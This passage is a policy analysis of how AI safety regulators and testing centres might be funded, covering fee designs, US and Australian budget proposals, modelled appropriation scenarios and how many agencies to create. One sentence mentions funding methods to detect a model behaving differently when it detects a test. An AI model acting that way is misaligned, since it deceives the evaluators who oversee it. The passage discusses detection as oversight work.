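Few other governments charge AI developers for oversight as New York does. California's similar law, SB 53, has no such assessment, and in Congress H.R. 9363 would leave CAISSI dependent on yearly appropriations. The EU's AI Act does not charge model developers for the AI Office, but the EU has charged very large online platforms and search engines for their supervision since 2023 under a different law. That fee cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide yearly profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar cap would exempt an AI developer with billions in sales but no profit. In September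 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out part of its method in the wrong type of legal act, though the court left the fees temporarily in force. New York could face a similar challenge if its department chose a measure for calculating fees without a proper rule.

### One hundred million dollars and five developers

Suppose a regulator costs $100 million a year to run and charges five developers in proportion to their revenue. The developers earn a total of $100 billion a year, so each pays 0.1% of its revenue. Then one of them, developer B, stops making frontier models.

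| Developer | Yearly revenue | Fee with five developers | Fee after B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $40 million | $57.1 million |
| B | $30 billion | $30 million | None |
| C | $15 billion | $15 million | $21.4 million |
| D | $10 billion | $10 million | $14.3 million |
| E | $5 billion | $5 million | $7.1 million |

If one of an AI regulator's five fee payers stops paying, the other four must each pay 43% more for the regulator to keep its budget. If the regulator keeps the rate at 0.1% instead, it loses $30 million and may have to dismiss nearly a third of its staff. By comparison, when one of 95 reactors closes, the others pay only about 1% more. An AI regulator would need a reserve because it would have so few payers. With $30 million saved, it could keep the rate steady for a year while the legislature decided what to do.

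The small number of payers also creates a conflict of interest. The regulator may lose 30% of its income if it orders B to withdraw its only frontier model. A fixed total removes that loss, but A, C, D and E then have to cover B's share, which gives them a reason to complain about the decision. Basing each year's bill on the previous year's revenue, and collecting it even from a developer that has since stopped, would help.

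If developers paid equal shares, as reactors do, each would owe $20 million, which is 0.05% of A's revenue and 0.4% of E's. A sixth company that had just passed New York's $500 million revenue threshold would owe $16.7 million, more than 3% of its revenue, compared with about $0.5 million under the revenue method. It might try to stay below the threshold to avoid the fee.

The regulator also has to decide which revenue to count. Suppose five developers pay fees in proportion to revenue. If one belongs to a group that earns $400 billion, mostly from advertising, and the other four earn $100 billion between them, the group would pay 80% of the total. It could reasonably object that advertising does not make its models more dangerous. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer but harder to check, since a company that builds a model into its search engine or office software does not sell the model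 separately.

### Who sets the fee and the targets

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. According to Harvard Magazine, critics warned when Congress passed the drug fee law that the FDA would become too dependent on the industry's money. The risk of capture depends partly on what companies can do with their payments.

A compulsory fee is safer than a voluntary gift, such as the credits that AI companies promised to Britain's biosecurity lab, because a drug company cannot withhold its fee when it dislikes a decision. But drug companies have a say in the whole program every five years. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, calls itself "a lead industry negotiator" of the latest agreement (BIO 2026). Patients and consumers had a smaller part. The FDA consulted their representatives in a separate series of meetings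 and, at a half-hour meeting on May 20, 2026, told them that the negotiations with industry were over, according to the minutes (FDA 2026). They could still comment in the autumn, and Congress can still change the agreement, but it would have to do so when most of the FDA's fee programs are about to expire.

The industry also has reasons to want a competent FDA. Doctors and patients trust a new drug partly because the agency has checked it, and a scandal over one product can hurt the sales of others. AI developers might value a respected test for the same reasons, particularly when they sell to banks and hospitals, but a developer racing a competitor to release a model may care more about speed.

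Nuclear companies have less influence over the terms. They can comment on the NRC's yearly fee rule, but Congress sets the total and statute sets the method. The recent pressure for faster decisions came through an order from the President, who may have listened to the industry. New York's arrangement is closer to the nuclear one. The department sets the charge, the act gives the fee no expiry date, and the fee clause sets no deadlines for the office.

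An AI fee would therefore be safest if the legislature set the regulator's total budget and the method for dividing it, and the regulator set its own testing schedule. Companies could still appeal a wrong bill. They also have a legitimate interest in the regulator's costs, because a regulator that can pass on all its expenses has little reason to save. The NRC bases its hourly rate on $788.9 million, about 40% of which is for agency support, such as management and office services, and license holders have an incentive to question that figure.

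### Whether fees should pay for research

The nuclear rules make a useful distinction between research funded by fees and research funded by taxpayers. Reactor owners pay for NRC studies of cracking in steam generators, cyberattacks on plants and computer models of reactor cooling, all of which help the agency judge the reactors it licenses. The law excludes university research and a nuclear science grant program from the fees, so taxpayers must fund that work.

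By the same reasoning, AI developers could pay for inspections, tests of their own models and research that improves those tests. Their fees could fund a method for checking whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, since the regulator could use it on every frontier model. General research on how to keep future AI systems under human control would also benefit people and companies that pay no fee, and some of it may take decades to produce anything a regulator can use.

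There is still a case for charging developers for this research, because they create the risk. A factory owner may likewise have to pay to clean up a polluted river that many others use. But such a charge is closer to a tax than a fee, because its size no longer depends on the cost of supervising the payer. A legislature should therefore vote on the rate openly and give the money to a research funder that does not license or inspect the companies. Otherwise the regulator could expand its grants at the companies' expense without anyone's approval, and the companies could cite that spending to argue for a smaller inspection budget.

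## Proposals for larger AI safety budgets, tested with figures

Several advocates and legislators want AI safety budgets many times larger than today's. The most expensive priced American proposal would cost up to $1.05 billion over five years, while CAISI has received $10 million a year. A legislature could fund such a program through annual votes, a single five-year vote, or a mix of the two, and that choice affects how much money arrives. The size of the public budget also depends on how much testing private companies can pay for.

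### What each proposal asks for

| Proposal | Sum | Source of money | Agency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National center (CAISI+) | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million for setup | New appropriations | Commerce Department | Five-year authorization |
| Great American AI Act, draft | $100 million a year | Appropriations, plus fees | CAISSI | Fiscal 2027–2029 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the summary | New Department of AI | None in the summary |
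| Larger Australian institute | Up to A$100 million a year | Federal budget | Australian AI Safety Institute | No end date |
| Fixed share for safety | A percentage of AI research spending | Research budgets | Any agency that funds AI research | As long as the rule lasts |

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding CAISI into a national center called CAISI+. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff, and its director could take urgent warnings straight to the President. Including setup, the center would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion over five years if it ran at full cost from the start.

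The slowest part to build would be a computing facility secure enough to stop hostile states from stealing the developers' models it holds. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters, but nobody has yet built a data center that secure. The memo proposes a five-year authorization with a GAO review in the third year. The money would have to come from the multi-year appropriation that the memo also recommends, but the memo doesn't say how many years it should cover.

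Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. The text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) only authorizes $300 million over three years for CAISSI, although Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the bill would "fund" the center with that sum. H.R. 9363 would likewise authorize $20 million a year. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* was also seeking more money for the center through the 2027 appropriations, which would have to provide the funds.

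Under the draft, CAISSI could charge large developers and licensed auditors fees that cover up to its full costs and, unlike the FDA, could spend them without further appropriation. But it would first have to set the fees through a formal rule, and its powers under the act would end three years after enactment. If the rule took a year, CAISSI could collect fees for two years.

In June many observers doubted that the bill would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Obernolte still hopes the House can pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*.

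Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a cabinet-level department with far more power. Developers would have to submit plans before building advanced models and get final approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, says the department would also monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The summary includes no cost estimate for any of this work. The department would probably need more staff than the EU's AI Office, which has about 145 and does not have to approve each model in advance.

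The missing budget matters because the bill would pause advanced AI development until the new department is working and has written its rules. If Congress passed the bill but underfunded the department, the pause would last longer. That would give developers a reason to lobby for the department's funding, and people who wanted the pause to continue a reason to oppose it. The bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

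The Australian proposal appeared in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations. Australia has promised its new institute A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year, so A$100 million a year would be about 13 times as much. The article argues that Britain's institute was able to test Anthropic's Mythos early because it has 16 times as much money as Australia's.

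Money probably helps an institute get access to models, since a developer gains little from giving a model to an office that can't test it. But CAISSI also seems to have tested Mythos, on about an eighth of AISI's budget, and AISI's budget did not protect its access when President Trump intervened in September 2026. Australia could spend the full A$100 million and still depend on the goodwill of American companies and the American government.

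Some proposals would reserve a fixed percentage of AI research spending for safety instead of budgeting for specific tasks. A tenth of the $655.2 million that NSF requested for AI research in fiscal 2027 would be $65.5 million, and a third would be $218 million. Agencies could meet part of either target by relabeling projects they already fund. A share of research spending would also do little to fund inspectors or the secure computing that testers need.

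### Whether companies should pay for the testing

Developers know their own models best, can afford to test them, and can pay specialists far more than a government can. The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to hire external auditors at their own expense. If those audits work, taxpayers may not need to pay for a large testing center.

Governments also have trouble spending the money they already have for this work. NIST's AI program, for example, committed only 75% of its funds in fiscal 2025. If CAISI received $100 million and committed the same share, $25 million would be uncommitted at the end of the first year. Even the smallest version of CAISI+ would need more technical staff than the 67 full-time employees, technical and non-technical, that the AI program paid for in fiscal 2025.

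Congress could make hiring easier by passing the draft Great American AI Act, which would let the Commerce Department pay CAISSI's specialists up to the Vice President's salary and would abolish a limit of 15 on certain special appointments at NIST. Many specialists would still earn less than at an AI company, but CAISSI would not need to match companies' pay for everyone, because some people want to do public work for a few years. The draft would also let CAISSI keep unspent money until it finds them.

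Supporters of public testing reply that some tests need the government. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may use secret weapons data, which ordinary auditors are not allowed to see. Some tests also require a full copy of the model, and the Federation of American Scientists' memo warns that a copy outside the developer's computers gives thieves another target. Auditors can avoid that risk by working on the developer's machines, but the developer can then watch how they test.

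The draft act would give private auditors better access than the government's own testers would have. Each large developer would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months and open its records, staff and systems to it, according to Broadband Breakfast. CAISSI, a center that could cost taxpayers $100 million a year, would license the auditors and read their reports, but its own assessments would still rely on public or voluntarily provided information.

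The auditors' independence is less certain because developers would choose and pay them, and an auditor known for finding serious faults might lose customers. CAISSI could revoke the license of an auditor that was not independent, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But the act would protect auditors from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, so they would have less reason to audit carefully. CAISSI could reduce the developers' influence by assigning auditors at random and collecting the payment itself.

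Government agencies can test AI systems without publishing the results, as CAISSI has done. Under the draft act, the center could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no government body could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Developers would have to publish their own risk assessments but could redact trade secrets. To make independent test results public, a legislature has to require publication by law, whether a company or an agency does the testing.

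On balance, companies should pay for routine tests of their own models, while public money is better spent on tests that use secret information and on repeating some of the auditors' work. Casar objected that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". Drug companies do pay for their own clinical trials, but the FDA examines the data and decides whether they may sell the drug.

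### A program of $150 million a year

Suppose a government wants to spend $150 million a year for five years, or $750 million in total. Evaluation and research would each get $60 million a year, and a regulator would get $30 million. The legislature votes on each of the three budget lines every year. Each vote has an 80% chance of granting full funding, regardless of how the others turn out. These chances are assumptions for comparing the designs, not forecasts about Congress.

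The chance that all three lines get full funding in a given year is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or 51%. The chance that this happens five years in a row is 0.512⁵, or 3.5%.

Now suppose a budget line still gets half its money when the vote fails. On average, it receives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% of its planned funding, so the whole program averages $135 million a year, or $675 million over five years.

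The 10% loss is an average. Evaluation would get $60 million in most years and $30 million in others, with only a 33% chance of avoiding a cut for five years. If half the testers leave in a bad year, the office can't easily rehire them when its budget recovers. Half the money for a secure computing facility may not buy a usable one. The average budget therefore overstates what the program would achieve.

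The government could instead ask for all five years in one vote, with a 60% chance of passing. If it passes, every line gets its full budget for five years. The average then depends on what happens after a defeat:

- If the program gets nothing, average spending is 60% of $750 million, or $450 million. The vote would need a 90% chance of passing to match the $675 million from yearly votes.
- If the program gets half its budget, the average is $600 million, and the vote would need an 80% chance.
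- If supporters go back to yearly votes, the average is 0.6 × $750 million + 0.4 × $675 million = $720 million.

Returning to yearly votes seems the most realistic outcome, because a legislature that rejects a five-year commitment can still fund the first year. But supporters may lose time, and if the program spent its first year at half its budget before the yearly votes began, the average would be $696 million.

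A hybrid would guarantee each line $30 million a year, or $90 million in total, to pay for permanent staff and facilities. The other $60 million would be a reserve that the legislature votes on each year. The legislature would first split the reserve equally between evaluation and research, giving the same initial budgets as before, and could change the split later.

If the guarantee passes, the program gets at least $120 million every year, even when the reserve is cut in half. Suppose the guarantee has a 60% chance of passing, the reserve has an 80% chance of full funding each year, and supporters return to yearly votes on all three lines if the guarantee fails. Average spending is then $702 million.

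| Design | Average over five years | Chance that every line gets full funding for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly votes | $675 million | 3.5% |
| One five-year vote, then yearly votes if it fails | $720 million | 61% |
| Guaranteed base and yearly reserve, with the same fallback | $702 million | 21% |

Under these assumptions, the single five-year vote gives the most money on average and the best chance of an uninterrupted program. A guarantee of $90 million might be easier to pass than one of $150 million, but even an 80% chance of passing would raise the hybrid's average only to $711 million.

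### Three ways the result can change

The votes may not be independent. If one dispute over the whole budget decides them all, the three lines succeed or fail together. All three then get full funding in 80% of years instead of 51%, and the chance that they get it in all five years is 33%. The average is still $675 million, but the program falls to $75 million one year in five, compared with one year in 125 when the votes are independent.

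The result of one year's vote may also carry over to the next. In the extreme case, the first vote decides all five years, and yearly voting has an 80% chance of providing the full $750 million, compared with 60% for the single five-year vote. CAISSI's three identical appropriations suggest that yearly decisions do tend to repeat.

A legislature or government can also reopen a five-year plan. Suppose that at the start of each year after the first, it has a 10% chance of halving the plan's remaining budget. The chance of five full years falls from 61% to 41%, and average spending falls from $720 million to $679 million, barely more than under yearly votes. A five-year plan is therefore worth much less in a country where new governments cancel their predecessors' agreements, as the Commerce Department did with Natcast. But governments can also reopen a plan to add money, as Britain did for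 AISI.

The initial split between research and evaluation may also be wrong. Suppose that after one year evaluation needs $90 million, while research can make good use of only $30 million. Under a fixed five-year plan, $30 million a year goes to research projects that are not worth funding, and evaluation is short by the same amount. The hybrid can move its whole reserve to evaluation, and a legislature that votes every year can change the budget lines.

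| Design | Useful spending if the new split takes effect at once | Useful spending if it takes an extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly votes | $675 million | $651 million |
| One five-year vote, with the fallback | $648 million | $638 million |
| Guaranteed base and yearly reserve, with the fallback | $702 million | $676 million |

The five-year vote drops from first place to last, and the hybrid is now best. The ranking depends on how much of the extra research money is wasted. If half of it is wasted, the five-year vote yields $684 million of useful spending when the others adjust at once. That puts it ahead of yearly votes again but still behind the hybrid.

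A five-year vote is therefore best when officials know what the work will cost and the next government is likely to keep the promise. The hybrid is better when officials know they will need testers and secure computers but don't know what they will test.

### What rapid progress does to a budget

One measure of AI progress is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. If that length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, about 23-fold in 18 months and 512-fold in three years. If it doubles once a year, it grows only eightfold in three years. Nobody can be confident that either rate will last for five years, which is a reason not to fix every part of the budget for that long.

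Suppose testers have a set of tasks that take a person between one and eight hours, and today's best model can complete those that take about one hour. At the faster rate, the best model could complete the eight-hour tasks a year later, and the set could no longer distinguish it well from stronger models. The testers would need longer tasks, which cost more to prepare. Paying ten experts $150 an hour to each try a task and check how long it takes costs $1,500 for a one-hour task and $12,000 for an eight-hour task. The evaluation budget may therefore have to grow even if the number of models stays the same, although AI tools may do some of the testers' work.

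Even with a yearly vote, an official who proposes a new kind of test in the regular US budget round waits about 18 months for the money. By then the length of the tasks could have grown 23-fold. The hybrid has the same problem if the government must plan its reserve spending that far ahead. It works better if the legislature approves the reserve without allocating all of it. For example, officials could hold back $20 million of the $60 million and spend it within weeks of a surprising release, as long as they told legislators what it was for.

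A five-year plan that fixes every test in advance would suffer most as models change. Its buildings and staff would stay useful longer than its tests, because a secure laboratory can be used to test new models and someone who has learned to investigate one model can usually investigate another. Buildings and staff also take the longest to acquire, since CAISI+ would need at least 18 months to reach full capacity.

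The review dates in the proposals also look late. At the faster rate, a GAO review in the third year of CAISI+ would come after as much as a 512-fold change. The Great American AI Act would have CAISSI's director recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2028. These include the definition of a frontier model, which is currently any broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The recommendations would help keep the oversight rules current only if Congress acted on them.

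### One strong agency or several

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes current bills that would put different agencies in charge. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead the testing of models, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent safety agency. If Congress passed the first two bills without coordinating them, two departments could give a developer different orders about the same model.

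A single agency would bring scarce specialists together. If the government could recruit only 120 experts on frontier models, one office could have separate teams for cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, while four agencies with 30 each would struggle to cover all three. But no new department could quickly reproduce the expertise of the nuclear weapons laboratories or the NSA, and moving their staff would disrupt existing work. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Energy Department and NIST would run shared test facilities in coordination with NSF. CAISSI would still need other agencies' expertise, and users of the national laboratories would normally have to pay for the laboratories' services.

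The draft also requires the Commerce Department to avoid duplicating the Energy Department's work. Avoiding duplication makes sense for computers and paperwork, but some repeated tests are useful. If one team misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time, two teams whose mistakes are independent will both miss it only 4% of the time. If they use the same methods and data, the second team may repeat the first team's mistake and add little. A coordinator should keep a few separate tests of the most serious dangers and cut duplication elsewhere.

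Independence is a problem for both arrangements. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, a column hostile to the Sanders and Casar bill, warns that a cabinet-level regulator could become politicized. CAISSI's troubles in 2026 make the worry reasonable. Dividing the work among several agencies would only partly solve this, because the same President can give orders to most of them. Still, silencing them all would take more orders, and staff at one agency might notice that another had dropped a finding.

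An agency can also have conflicting duties, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before Congress split it. Under the Great American AI Act, CAISSI would work to speed up the adoption of secure AI systems while also measuring AI's national security risks. The director of CAISI+ would be the President's main adviser on AI risks. That role could get a warning heard quickly, but it could also make it harder for the director to contradict the President in public.

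Combining the budgets in one agency changes the odds in the same way as linking the votes. Full funding becomes more likely, but if the single vote fails, testing, research and regulation all lose half their money at once. A bad appointment or a successful cyberattack on the agency would also affect all three, whereas several agencies can keep part of the work going.

A sensible compromise would give one center the lead on frontier testing and enough money to pay other agencies for help. In the example, the center could set aside $15 million of its $60 million for nuclear, biological and cyber specialists at those agencies. The regulator and the research funder would have separate leaders and budgets, so the people who decide on penalties would not depend on the testers for money. Funding this arrangement would still take several votes, so it would benefit most from a guaranteed minimum for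 each budget line.
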